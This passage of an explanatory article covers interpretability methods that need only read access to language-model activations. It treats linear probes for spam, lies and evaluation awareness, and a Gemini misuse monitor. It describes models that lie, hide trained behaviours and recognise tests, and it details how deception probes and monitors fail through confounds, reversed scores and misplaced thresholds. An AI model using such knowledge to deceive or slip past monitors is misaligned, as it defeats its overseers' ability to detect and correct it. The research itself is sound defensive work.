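# Interpretability methods that need only read access to language model activations

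## What activation-only access provides and how its costs are counted

Interpretability researchers try to explain what a neural network does by examining the numbers inside it. In language models, they mainly study activations, which are lists of numbers that the model computes for each piece of text as it predicts the next piece. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) describe activations as rich in information about the model's computations but opaque to a human reader as raw numbers.

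Some interpretability methods only read a model's activations. Others change activations and observe the effect on the output, or work directly on the weights, the learned numbers that define the model. Researchers are limited to read-only methods when an interface accepts text and returns activations but gives no other access to the model, perhaps because its owner keeps the weights private. These methods include probes (small classifiers trained on activations), lenses (maps from activations to words), sparse autoencoders (learned dictionaries of directions), comparisons between models, anomaly detectors, and language models trained to describe another model's activations in prose. The amount of data they need varies by several orders of magnitude, and some depend on components that only someone with fuller access could have made.

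### From tokens to a grid of vectors

A language model first splits its input into tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. Each token occupies one position in the sequence. For each position, the model looks up a starting vector in a table. This vector has d entries, where d is the model's width, and it begins the residual stream, a running total that the rest of the model adds to.

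Nearly all current language models are transformers, which process the residual stream through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention step, which brings in information from other positions, and a feed-forward step, which works on each position separately. Both steps add their results to the running vector. Writing h(t, l) for the vector at position t after layer l:

h(t, l) = h(t, l − 1) + attention output + feed-forward output

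A prompt of T tokens in a model of L layers therefore produces a grid of T × L vectors, each with d entries. One cell of the grid is one activation, also known as a hidden state. (Models compute other intermediate numbers inside the attention and feed-forward steps, and some interfaces return those too, but the residual stream is the usual material.)

Attention in these models runs in one direction, so the vector at position t depends only on tokens 1 to t. The activations at the first token of a prompt are therefore the same whatever follows it. Only the vector at the last position is computed from the whole prompt, so researchers who want a single vector per prompt commonly use that one.

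To predict the next token, the model takes the last position's vector after the final layer and normalises it. In the most common version it divides every entry by the root mean square of all the entries, then multiplies each by a learned constant. The unembedding matrix, which has one row of d numbers for each token in the vocabulary, turns the result into scores:

score of token v = (row v of the unembedding matrix) · (normalised final vector)

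The softmax function converts these scores, called logits, into probabilities. The model selects a token, appends it to the sequence and runs again. Generated text also has columns in the grid, so a researcher can read activations over the model's answer as well as the prompt.

### What a read-only interface returns and withholds

With read-only access, the user chooses the input text, layers and positions, and receives the corresponding activation vectors, usually along with the generated text. The user cannot change a vector and have the model continue from the new value, and does not get gradients, which measure how fast an output would change if an activation or weight changed slightly. The weights, including the unembedding matrix, stay on the server, so a user who needs that matrix has to find it elsewhere or estimate it from the model's outputs.

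*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) sorts outside access into black-box, grey-box and white-box levels. At the black-box level, an evaluator sends queries and sees outputs, sometimes with the model's written reasoning. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) describes this as typical of most current third-party evaluations. Read-only access fits the grey-box level imperfectly, because evaluators at that level can observe activations and token probabilities but can also fine-tune the model on their own data, which read-only access rules out. White-box access lets the evaluator change internal states and obtain gradients.

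*NNsight and NDIF* (Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues, 2024) represents an experiment on a model as a graph attached to the model's own computation graph. Connections that carry values from the model into the experiment are called "getters", and those that carry values back are called "setters". In these terms, a read-only experiment is one that has getters but no setters and requests no gradients.

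Model owners have a reason to grant access only to activations. Charnock and colleagues point out that an interface can support deeper analysis while the model's parameters stay on the developer's servers. They also warn that outsiders can work out a model's hidden dimension by analysing the token probabilities it returns. Activation access leaks this information directly, since the hidden dimension is the number of entries in a residual-stream vector.

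Access to activations solves only some of the problems with studying a closed model. In *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?*, Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues (2026) judge that closed systems that return only text are insufficient for research on a model's internal mechanisms, and that open-weight models are sometimes sufficient. An activation interface supplies some of the information they identify as missing, but two other obstacles they describe can remain. Providers update models without reliable version labels, and commercial products surround the model with hidden system prompts, filters and other components. Both would damage a read-only study. Each weight in a probe applies to a particular entry of an activation vector, and a model update can change what that entry encodes. A hidden system prompt puts unseen tokens before the user's text, and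 these affect every later activation through attention. The interface should therefore also report a fixed model version and the complete token sequence, because without them the activations are hard to interpret and harder to reproduce.

### Positions, layers, examples and supplied parts

Four quantities describe what a read-only method costs.

- Positions: how many tokens' vectors the method uses from each input. It may take the last one, an average over all of them, or every one separately.
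- Layers: how many rows of the grid it uses. A finished probe often reads one layer, but its maker may have compared all of them to find it.
- Examples: how many inputs the method needs, and how many need labels. The right unit is the independent input. Five hundred positions from one prompt share an author, a topic and usually a label, and they do not amount to five hundred examples.
- Supplied parts: anything besides activations, such as labels, an unembedding matrix, a trained dictionary, or a reference set of trusted inputs.

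Each of these can differ between fitting a method and applying it. Fitting means learning the method's parameters from data, and applying means running the fitted method on new activations. A linear probe needs labelled examples when it is fitted and one vector at a time when it is applied. Fitting it usually involves gradients, but these are gradients of the probe's error with respect to its own weights, so the user can compute them on a laptop without using the language model.

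The natural language autoencoders of Fraser-Taliente and colleagues need very different access for fitting and for use. The system trains one language model to describe an activation in text and another to reconstruct the activation from that text. Both start as copies of the model under study, so fitting requires its weights. But the team released trained versions for several open models, and using one requires only activations from the matching model and enough hardware to run a describer as large as that model. Listing such a method simply as "needs weights" or "needs only activations" would be misleading.

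### The storage arithmetic

Meta's open-weight Llama 3.1 70B has a width of 8,192 and 80 layers. At two bytes per number, one vector takes 8,192 × 2 = 16,384 bytes, or about 16 kB. The following totals are for a modest dataset of 10,000 prompts, each 500 tokens long.

| What the user keeps | Vectors | Size |
|---|---|---|
| Last position, one layer | 10,000 | 164 MB |
| Last position, all 80 layers | 800,000 | 13 GB |
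| Every position, one layer | 5 million | 82 GB |
| Every position, every layer | 400 million | 6.6 TB |

The smallest of these takes up little space on a laptop's disk, while the largest needs a server. At roughly four characters per token, the prompts come to about 20 MB, so the full grid is more than 300,000 times their size.

Any model parts supplied with the activations also take up storage. For a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, the unembedding matrix has about 1.05 billion entries, or 2.1 GB, regardless of the number of prompts.

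Pooling by averaging the 500 vectors of each prompt brings one layer back down to 164 MB, but loses track of which token contributed what. Applying a finished method can take even less storage, because the user can score each vector as it arrives and then discard it. Five million scores at two bytes each take 10 MB. Fitting a method requires more storage, since training usually passes over the same activations many times and the alternative to keeping them is to run the language model again. Long inputs add to the problem. A single document of a million tokens fills about 16 GB at one layer, a difficulty Google's researchers faced when building a misuse monitor for long Gemini inputs.

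These calculations also assume that the server sends the user unprocessed activations. If the server can run the user's code, it can do the averaging or scoring itself and send only the result.

### Tools that return activations

NNsight, the software from Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues, lets users run experiments remotely and get back only the values they request. The user writes ordinary code in PyTorch, a standard neural network library, marks those values with a command called save, and sends the experiment to the National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF), a service that keeps large open-weight models loaded on shared hardware. The designers contrast this with Petals, a peer-to-peer system in which custom experiments require hidden states to travel between machines and back to the user, which adds substantial data transfer.

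They were responding to a gap in interpretability research on the most capable models. In their survey, 60.6% of papers since February 2023 studied models that scored below 40% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge on which leading models did far better. A model of 530 billion parameters needs about a terabyte of GPU memory just to load. A researcher who can pay for read access to a large model's activations avoids most of the engineering needed to run it, and for many of the methods described below, the returned data would fit on a memory stick.

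vLLM-Lens, a tool from the UK AI Security Institute, suits people who run the model themselves. It extends vLLM, a widely used program for fast text generation, so that residual-stream vectors come back with the generated text. In its developers' benchmark on a 30-billion-parameter model, extracting one layer at every token made generation about 20% slower than plain vLLM. They also ran three lie-detection probes over 371 samples on Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model with a trillion parameters, in under four and a half minutes on four machines. Both NNsight and vLLM-Lens can write activations as well as read them, so a study that uses these tools may be read-only by choice.

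Outsiders have far less access to closed models. Most third-party evaluations have tested model checkpoints through an API, according to *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026). In late 2026, outsiders get deeper access through negotiated placements inside the companies. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026), as quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), names four outside assessors, one of which, the interpretability company Goodfire, will analyse model internals. The terms of access vary. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announces "employee-like access" for the nonprofit METR, while Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* lists raw chains of thought but does not mention activations.

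### Scoring a detector

Many read-only methods produce a detector, a rule that gives each input a higher score the more likely it is to have some property, such as dishonesty. The usual measure of a detector's quality is the AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen positive example scores above a randomly chosen negative one, with ties counting half. Suppose three dishonest answers score 0.9, 0.8 and 0.4, and two honest ones score 0.5 and 0.1. The dishonest answer scores higher in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUC is 5/6, or about 0.83. An AUC of 0.5 is what guessing would give, and 1 is a perfect ranking.

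AUC does not determine where to set the alarm threshold. Once the user picks a threshold, the false-positive rate is the share of negative examples that score above it, and for a monitor on real traffic this can matter more than the AUC. If a service receives a million harmless requests and a hundred harmful ones a day, a detector that catches 90 of the harmful ones at a false-positive rate of 1% raises 10,090 alarms a day, and fewer than one in a hundred of them is real.

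All such figures should come from held-out examples, which played no part in fitting the method or choosing its layer and threshold. This is especially important because activations have so many dimensions. A linear probe on vectors of width 8,192 has 8,192 weights and a constant, so barring geometric coincidences it can reproduce any labelling of up to 8,193 examples, even a random one. A perfect score on a few hundred training examples is therefore no evidence that the probe works on new ones. Choosing the best of 80 layers by test score causes a milder version of this problem, because the best score will be partly luck.

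### Present in the activations, or used by the model

A high score on held-out inputs shows that information is present in the activations, meaning that a decoder can recover it from them. The model uses the information if changing it in the activations, with everything else fixed, would change the output. For example, if a prompt says that Anna buys three apples and then four more, and asks for the total, a probe may well recover from the activations that the buyer is a woman. That is no reason to think the model uses the buyer's sex to calculate the total, which is seven whether the buyer is a woman or a man.

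In the direct test, an experimenter replaces the part of the vector that encodes the buyer's sex with the value from a story about Peter, lets the model continue, and compares the answers. This requires write access. With read-only access, the user can still replace Anna with Peter in the prompt and read both sets of activations. If the answer stays the same, the name made no difference in that case. If the answer changes, the user cannot tell whether the direction that the probe found caused the change, because a new name alters the activations in many ways at once.

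The claim that activations contain a piece of information can also be weak. The activations at all positions generally carry enough information to reconstruct the text, so a sufficiently powerful decoder could recover the text and work out the answer itself, even if the language model had not. Researchers therefore favour simple decoders and restricted locations, such as a linear probe on one vector, and a comparison with a classifier that reads only the text is useful for the same reason. A linear probe that finds nothing does not show that the information is absent, because it may be stored in a form that no linear probe can extract, or the probe may have read the wrong layer.

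## Linear probes: detecting spam and dishonesty from a few labelled examples

A linear probe reduces an activation to a single number. It multiplies each entry of the vector h by a weight, sums the products and adds a constant:

score(h) = w · h + b

Inputs with a positive score get one label, such as spam, and the rest get the other. The weights w define a direction in the d-dimensional space of activations, and the score measures how far h lies along it. Llama 3.3 70B has d = 8,192, so running a finished probe on it takes 8,192 multiplications per vector. Finding w and working out what it responds to are harder.

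### Two ways to find the direction

The simplest method averages the activations of each class and subtracts:

w = μ₊ − μ₋

b = −w · (μ₊ + μ₋) / 2

Here μ₊ is the mean activation of the positive examples and μ₋ is the mean activation of the negative examples. The constant puts the boundary halfway between them. Computing the means requires only a running total for each class, so the user can discard each activation after adding it.

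Regularised logistic regression searches for the weights instead. It converts the score into a probability, p = 1 / (1 + e^(−score)), and chooses the w and b that minimise

−(1/N) Σ [ y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p) ] + α‖w‖²

where y is 1 for a positive example and 0 for a negative one. The sum is small when the probe gives the correct labels high probability. The last term penalises large weights. Without it, the search would never settle on data that a plane can separate, because scaling up w always improves the fit a little more.

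A two-dimensional example shows how the methods can differ. Suppose an activation has two entries, u and v, where u responds to spam and v mostly to the length of the message. Two spam messages have activations (2, 0) and (2, 8), and two ordinary ones have (0, 0) and (0, 4). The class means are (2, 4) and (0, 2), so the difference of means gives w = (2, 2) and b = −8. The direction w gives weight to length because the one long spam message raises the spam mean of v. The spam messages score −4 and 12, and the ordinary ones −8 and 0. The short spam message therefore ranks below the long ordinary one, and the AUC is 3/4.

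With w = (2, 0) and b = −2, both spam messages score 2 and both ordinary ones score −2, so each correct label gets a probability of 0.88 and the average loss is 0.13. The difference-of-means weights have an average loss of 1.18, mostly because they give the short spam message only a 1.8% chance of being spam. With a light penalty, the logistic regression weights point almost straight along u.

If logistic regression starts from zero weights on balanced data, its first gradient step goes along the difference of means, and later steps correct for the examples that still fit badly. Those corrections help when there are many examples, but with only four, the conclusion that length is irrelevant is little more than a guess. A third option, linear discriminant analysis, multiplies the difference of means by the inverse of the activations' covariance matrix, which shrinks directions that vary a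 lot within each class. At a width of 8,192, that matrix has 33.6 million distinct entries, far too many to estimate well from a few hundred examples.

### A handful of positives and many negatives

Anyone monitoring a model for rare misbehaviour is likely to have thousands of ordinary transcripts but perhaps only three confirmed bad ones. In *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, Tyagi and Heimersheim (2025) tested whether a probe can learn from such imbalanced data and whether the extra negative examples help.

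Their first task was to detect spam in Enron emails using activations from Gemma-2-9B, an open-weight Google model. They took the activations after layer 20, which an earlier study had found best for its own probes. The second task was to detect dishonest answers from Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct using activations after layer 50. For this they used MASK, a benchmark that uses neutral questions to establish what a model believes and then pressures it to say something else.

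Each input has many positions, so they compared four ways to pool them: the mean, the maximum, the last position alone, and a softmax-weighted average. (For a linear probe, scoring the mean activation gives the same number as averaging the scores from every position.) They fitted logistic regressions to the pooled vectors, along with a simpler detector that takes an input's cosine similarity to the mean of the positive examples and subtracts its similarity to the mean of the negative examples. They also tried attention probes and probes on sparse-autoencoder features.

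The researchers compared training on all the available negatives (1,750 emails or 340 MASK answers) with training on only as many negatives as positives. When using all the negatives, they weighted the linear probes' loss so that the positives counted as much in total as the negatives. The test sets were half positive and half negative. The following table gives the average gain from the extra negatives for the five probes with the highest AUC. Recall is the share of positives that a probe catches when its threshold is set so that it also flags 1% of negatives.

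| Test data | Positives in training | Change in AUC | Change in recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enron emails | 1–10 | +0.045 | +0.093 |
| Enron emails | 50–150 | 0.000 | +0.015 |
| MASK answers | 1–10 | +0.055 | +0.034 |
| MASK answers | 50–150 | +0.007 | +0.041 |
| SMS spam | 1–10 | +0.012 | −0.031 |
| SMS spam | 50–150 | −0.011 | −0.059 |

A rough calculation for the difference of means suggests why extra negatives help less when there are more positives. If the activations in each class have variance s² along some direction, the estimated difference between n₊ positives and n₋ negatives has error variance s²/n₊ + s²/n₋. With five examples of each class, that is 0.40s², and raising the negatives to 1,750 reduces it to about 0.20s². With 100 of each, the same change reduces it from 0.02s² to about 0.01s², a smaller reduction because the variance was already low. Adding negatives to a balanced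 set can at most halve the variance, because the uncertainty about the positives remains.

The last two rows of the table show results for the email probes on text messages. The extra negatives brought no clear benefit there and generally lowered recall somewhat. This is probably because they were all Enron emails, so the probe learned what one company's ordinary correspondence looks like, which is little help in telling spam from ordinary text messages.

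Tyagi and Heimersheim also had GPT-4o mini write more spam modelled on the real examples. Doubling the number of spam examples this way raised AUC by 0.026 and recall by 0.104 for the five best probes, about as much as doubling the number of real examples. Tripling worked best on average across all 13 probe designs. Performance fell at ten or twenty times the real number, especially for probes that started with very few real examples. A manual check found that some of the synthetic messages were near copies of each other.

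The spam probes generally improved with model size across the Qwen3 family, from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, most clearly with ten or fewer positive examples. The trend had exceptions, such as on text messages, where the 1.7-billion-parameter model beat the 4-billion one.

These results favour the method in one respect, because the researchers first removed every email that Gemma misclassified when asked directly whether it was spam. They did this to test whether a probe can find information the model already has, but it means that asking the model would sort the remaining emails perfectly. The experiment therefore shows that a probe can learn from very few examples to detect a distinction the model already makes, but not that probing works better than asking. The spam task also provides little evidence about behaviour that a model would hide when questioned. MASK comes closer to that case,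 because the model gives a false answer to a question it can answer correctly.

### Why a perfect fit on training data means little

Simple algebra shows why a linear probe can reproduce any labelling of up to d + 1 examples. Take d + 1 activations of width d and give each a target of +1 or −1, chosen by coin flips. A probe that hits every target must satisfy

w · hᵢ + b = tᵢ for i = 1, …, d + 1

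This is a system of d + 1 linear equations in d + 1 unknowns, the d weights and the constant. It has exactly one solution whenever the points are in general position, meaning that no hyperplane contains them all. In two dimensions, for example, a straight line can split any three points that are not on one line, however they are labelled.

Beyond d + 1 points, some labellings become impossible. Four points at the corners of a square have 16 labellings, and a line can separate 14 of them. The two exceptions put one label on each diagonal. In 1965 Thomas Cover derived the count for N points in general position:

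separable labellings = 2 × [ C(N − 1, 0) + C(N − 1, 1) + … + C(N − 1, d) ]

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. Setting N = 4 and d = 2 gives 2 × (1 + 3 + 3) = 14. Dividing by 2^N, the number of all labellings, gives the chance that a random one is separable. At a width of 8,192 the chance is 100% up to 8,193 examples and exactly one half at 16,386. The drop is steep: nearly every random labelling of 15,000 points is separable, but only about one in a million for 17,000.

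Most probing studies have far fewer examples than that. *RAPTOR* (2026) checked six datasets at 28 layers each and found that a linear classifier could fit the training labels without error in 152 of the 168 cases. Cover's count shows that a linear classifier could often fit meaningless labels perfectly too.

Testing a probe on held-out examples shows whether it has learned a real pattern or only fitted noise. *To See or To Please* (2026), a study of models that process images, gave random labels to 1,000 hidden states and trained a probe on them at every layer of three models. Accuracy on held-out states averaged between 0.478 and 0.486, and no layer exceeded 0.53, while probes for real differences between inputs reached at least 0.99. The regularisation penalty also helps, because it discourages the large weights that fitting noise often requires. Neither method protects against labels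 that correlate with something irrelevant in both the training and test data.

### Test data from elsewhere

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a model can tell a test from ordinary use, a property known as evaluation awareness. The obvious data for training a probe are benchmark questions and real user chats. But benchmark questions, unlike chats, are often multiple-choice or follow a fixed template, so the probe could separate the two by format alone. Testing it on a held-out portion of the same data would not reveal the problem, because the same format differences are present there.

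Devbunova (2026), in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, tested whether a probe trained to distinguish tests from ordinary user prompts was detecting their purpose or only their format. The study trained the probe on last-position activations of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, using 1,076 benchmark questions and 1,076 user prompts of matching length. A language model then rewrote user prompts in benchmark format without making them tests. The probe classified 94.5% of the rewritten prompts as tests but none of a set of conversational test items, which showed that it had learned to recognise format.

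Retraining the probe on all four combinations of format and purpose reduced its error on rewritten prompts to 7.2%, and the retrained probe recognised every conversational test item. However, the new held-out prompts came from the same sources as the training prompts, so these results may reflect the probe learning to tell those sources apart.

In a stricter test, Wang, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models*, trained a logistic regression on last-position activations to distinguish 50,000 sentences from newspapers and books from copies they had spoiled by inserting, deleting or shuffling words. They chose the probe's layer and penalty on held-out synthetic pairs. On linguists' benchmarks, which contain quite different kinds of errors, the probe separated grammatical from ungrammatical sentences better than the probability that the model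 assigned to each sentence. For Gemma-2-9B, the English-trained probe reached an AUC of 0.83 on Swedish, against 0.66 for probability.

Another test used sentences that were all grammatical but varied in plausibility. The probe was worse than probability at distinguishing plausible sentences from implausible ones, as a probe for grammar should be. Few papers in this literature include a test that a probe should score low on, and such a test is good evidence about what the probe detects.

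Changing only the topic is a weak test of a lie probe. *Rift* (2026) trained lie probes on 12 facts from one field, such as geography, and got an AUC of 1.0 on the other two fields it tested. But every lie followed the same template, and *Rift* acknowledges that the probe may have learned to recognise the template.

### Control tasks and text baselines

A control with randomly shuffled labels can miss memorisation that helps a probe on new examples. If every training example gets its own random label, memorising those labels doesn't help on new examples, so the control always scores near chance. But real labels often correlate with something that recurs across examples. Most English words, for instance, are nearly always the same part of speech, so a probe could learn a list of words and their usual tags and do well on new sentences without reading any grammar from the activations.

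Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, devised a control for this case. They gave each word in the vocabulary a random tag out of 45 and kept it the same wherever the word appeared. A probe can succeed at this task only by identifying the word and memorising its tag. They defined selectivity as accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task. On activations from ELMo, a language model of 2018, they found:

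| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Network with one hidden layer | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |

The two probes look equally good without the control, which shows how much the network can memorise. The control also affects how layers compare. ELMo's first layer had higher accuracy than the second (97.2% against 96.6%) but lower selectivity (26.0 against 31.4). This suggests that part of the first layer's lead in accuracy came from word identity being easier to read there.

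The control has to match whatever recurs in the data. For email, it might assign each sender a random label and test whether the probe predicts that label on new messages. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) applies the idea to positions in a chain of reasoning. One of its controls gives all states at a position the same random label, and another shuffles the real labels within each position.

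A text baseline measures how well a classifier can do without activations. *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (2026) fits a classifier to the frequencies of three- to five-character sequences in the input, which takes little compute and picks up most giveaway words. Sometimes a single rule is enough. In *The Geometry of Lies*, Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues (2026) studied a dataset in which a model falsely denies knowing the answers to hazardous questions. A rule that checked only whether the reply denied knowledge had an AUC of 0.916, so a probe that scores 0.9 on this data may be detecting only the denial.

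They therefore also tested on the 190 replies from Llama 3.3 70B that consisted of the same sentence, "I do not know the answer." Of these, 78 were lies and 112 were honest. Because the wording was identical, it could not be used to tell the lies from the honest replies, though the questions still differed. On these replies, every direction they had built by contrasting deceptive with honest role-play scored within the range of 1,000 random directions.

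A direction for knowledge did better. It was the difference between the model's mean activations on scripted denials placed after 60 questions it could answer and on the same denials placed after 60 questions nobody could answer. This direction separated lies from identically worded honest denials on two of four models, narrowly on a third, and not on the fourth.

### Choosing the layer and position

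The best layer varies with the model and the property, so most researchers try several. Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues (2025) tried all 80 layers of Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct in *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models*. They computed one difference-of-means probe per layer from each of six training sets, 480 probes in total. To score a prompt, they took the dot product of the probe and the activation at every position and averaged the results. For each training set, they kept the layer with the highest AUC on one benchmark of test and deployment prompts.

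The strongest probe read layer 24 and had an AUC of 0.829. A probe trained on simpler pairs reached 0.816 at layer 23, and the weakest of the six reached 0.642 at layer 71. The best layers were thus less than a third of the way through the model. These scores are somewhat inflated, because the researchers chose the layers using the same benchmark they used for scoring, and also trained the strongest probe on data from it.

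They compared the 0.816 probe with three baselines: a random direction (0.517), prompt length (0.584) and a count of special characters (0.598). They concluded that the probe had learned meaningful features rather than spurious ones. Devbunova's result, on a smaller Llama model, makes that hard to accept as it stands. Length and punctuation are weak proxies for format. Devbunova also matched prompts for length, tried ten layers, and reported misclassification of about 94% at each of the five layers shown in detail. Testing more layers can show where a probe scores highest, but not whether it detects the intended property, because a confound in the data affects every layer's score.

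Sweeps can lead to the wrong choice of layer. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) rebuilt eight probes from earlier work and, for each, chose the earliest layer with the best score on held-out training data. For two of them, this rule picked layers 4 and 5, probably because the training task was easy to solve from surface cues. When the researchers chose again using a separate role-play dataset, they got layers 22 and 36.

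Position matters in a similar way. In *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes* (2025), which set the pattern for much of the later work, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues trained a probe to detect the intention to deceive. They placed each of a set of simple factual statements after two instructions, one to act as an honest person and one to act as a deceptive one. The reply is the same in both cases, for instance a sentence beginning "The blue whale is the…", and a logistic regression learns to classify which instruction came before it. They trained on the activations at every position of the reply except the last five. Leaving those out removes the end of the statement, so the probe can't rely on whether the statement is true. At test time they averaged the scores over the whole reply.

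Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, measured how much such choices matter by training 2,000 probes of this kind on Gemma 2 9B with different instruction pairs, facts, layers and positions. The wording of the instructions explained 70.6% of the variance in AUC, the layer 2.7%, the facts 2.5% and the positions 0.6%. On Llama 3.3 70B, the instructions explained 71.0% and the layer 5.8%. The Gemma comparison covered only layers 20, 25 and 31, so it shows that neighbouring layers in the middle and later part of a model give similar results, but not how well an early layer would do.

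Detecting evaluation awareness appears more sensitive to position. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) used a model that emits a marker, which served as the label, and compared ten probes at different points in its response. The probe just before the model began to reason did best, with a median AUC of 0.661 over four benchmarks. Further into the reasoning, scores on two of the benchmarks fell to about chance. One probe scored 0.931 on a single benchmark but had a median of 0.485 over all four, so testing it on that benchmark alone would have been misleading.

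### Do deception probes transfer?

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues reported that a probe trained on these plain facts detected concealed insider trading and deliberate underperformance with AUCs above 0.96. Several teams re-examined the approach in 2026 and got mostly discouraging results.

*Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026) replicated the probe and found an error in how the released code set the alarm threshold. The method calls for averaging the token scores within each harmless reply and setting the threshold so that 1% of these averages exceed it. The code instead pooled the individual token scores from all the replies and used their 99th percentile. Correcting the error lowered the share of lies caught on a role-play dataset from 96% to 73.2% but left the AUC unchanged.

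They then fitted probes to 31 open-weight models induced to lie by system prompts, and to 13 models they had trained to hide a behaviour, such as assuming that the user is female, and to deny it. They checked the trained models' written reasoning to confirm that the models held the beliefs they denied. The probe's median balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on lies and on honest answers) was 0.85 on the underlying models' prompted lies and 0.52 on the trained models, where guessing would score 0.5. AUC fell less, from 0.91 to 0.75, so the probe still ranked lies above honest answers more often than not, and part of the failure came from a threshold that no longer separated the two well.

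A different probe performed better on the trained models, with a balanced accuracy of 0.65. It reads the activation at the yes or no that follows the question "did you lie?", which is put to the model after each answer.

Probes often miss dishonesty in datasets other than the one they were built from, not only when the lies change from prompted to trained. Natarajan and colleagues found that the standard instruction pair gave an AUC of 0.374 on one part of MASK, where the model lies about facts it knows, so honest answers tended to score as more deceptive than lies. Instructions about lying under pressure raised this to 0.697, but the researchers found that pair by looking at test results. When they trained probes on each test dataset, the AUC was at least 0.993 on nine of ten, which suggests that the activations do distinguish lies from honest answers within each dataset.

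von Klinski and colleagues looked for what the probes read instead. They had models answer factual questions both as an ordinary assistant and in roles such as a flat-earther, and counted any answer that contradicted the assistant's normal view as false. In this arrangement the system prompt gives the label away, since only the role-players answer falsely. So they also placed the true and the false answers after the same role-play prompt. In a further test, the wrong answer followed a formatting instruction and the right one broke it. An AUC below 0.5 means that a probe tended to take true answers for false ones. Results for four of the probes on Llama 3.3 70B were:

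| Probe's training data | Separate prompts | Same prompt | Right answer breaks an instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest and deceptive instructions (Goldowsky-Dill) | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.170 |
| "Did you lie?" follow-up (Cooney) | 0.901 | 0.328 | 0.141 |
| 129,776 paired chat replies (Cundy and Gleave) | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.032 |
| Simple facts, some with an instruction to answer wrongly (von Klinski) | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 |

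All but one of the older probes scored below chance on the last test, and the exception scored below chance on two of the study's four other tests. The older probes had learned in part to detect disobedience, which accompanies dishonesty in most training data because developers train models to be honest. Using the largest training set did not prevent this. The new probe's perfect score is weaker evidence of progress because the researchers designed its training data with these confounds in mind, but its score of 0.976 on role-play is a real improvement. The researchers expect that other confounds remain.

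Natarajan and colleagues take the large influence of the instructions as a sign that instruction-pair probes capture deceptive intent. But the two halves of the training data differ only in the instruction, so a probe could equally respond to the model being told to deceive, or to obedience and disobedience more generally. The last column of the table at least partly favours the second reading.

Al Zami and colleagues worked under conditions close to read-only access, running their forward passes remotely on NDIF. Liars' Bench is a collection of 72,863 lies and honest answers in seven datasets. Its published probe, which reads layer 20 of Llama 3.3 70B, had an AUC of 0.12 on false denials of hazardous knowledge, meaning it usually scored these lies as more honest than the honest answers. A probe trained in the same way at the middle layer ranked these lies well but flagged none of them at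 the benchmark's threshold. Someone with labels for the new data could fix the first probe by reversing its sign and the second by moving its threshold. A monitor in use has no such labels, so its operator could not tell that the scores were reversed.

Broader training data may help, although the evidence is mixed. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) found that a Llama 3.3 70B probe trained on one unusual kind of lie had an AUC of about 0.28 on ordinary falsehoods, while a probe trained on every kind did well on all of them. This shows that one direction can fit many known kinds of lie, which is easier than catching an unknown kind. When Cooney and colleagues used more varied training data on their 31 models, median balanced accuracy fell from 0.84 to 0.81.

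### What linear probes need

The studies above differ far more in their labelled data than in how much of the grid they read.

| Study | Positions per input | Layers | Data for fitting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tyagi and Heimersheim | All, pooled, or the last | 1 | 1–150 positives, up to 1,750 negatives |
| Devbunova | Last | 10 compared | 1,076 prompts per class |
| Natarajan and colleagues | Reply except last five | 3 compared, 1 kept | About 200 facts, each under two instructions |
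| Al Zami and colleagues, knowledge direction | Reply, averaged | 16 compared, 1 main | 120 questions, two replies each |
| Wang and colleagues | Last | All compared, 1 kept | 50,000 sentences and spoiled copies |

Labels often take little work to produce because the researcher creates the difference between the examples, by changing an instruction or scrambling a sentence. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) builds a direction from only 16 pairs of prompts, matched in style, length and topic. Labels on independent test data, such as human judgements of grammar or lies that a model told without being instructed to, take more work to collect. A probe needs some of these before anyone can trust it on new inputs.

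For a model of width 8,192, one pooled vector from each of 2,000 inputs takes up 33 MB at a single layer and 2.6 GB at all 80. Once the user has chosen a layer, the finished probe takes up about 16 kB and needs only that layer's activations, not the model's weights, gradients or unembedding matrix. Filtering examples by the model's knowledge, as Tyagi and Heimersheim did, also requires the model's answers to direct questions, which an interface that returns generated text can supply.

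## Nonlinear probes over many positions: the misuse monitor for Gemini

Most of the probes described so far worked on short texts and reduced each to a single vector or an average score. Google's Gemini models accept inputs of about a million tokens, and a request for help with a cyberattack may take up only a few dozen of them. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes how Google DeepMind built probes to flag such requests. The probes read activations from one layer, halfway through Gemini 2.5 Flash, and the results informed the monitors Google deployed in its products. Much of the work went into pooling, which combines information from all the tokens into one score, because pooling rules that did well on short prompts failed on long ones.

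### Four pooling rules

Write hⱼ for the activation at position j of a prompt with n tokens. A mean-pooled linear probe averages the scores of all positions:

mean = (1/n) Σ w · hⱼ

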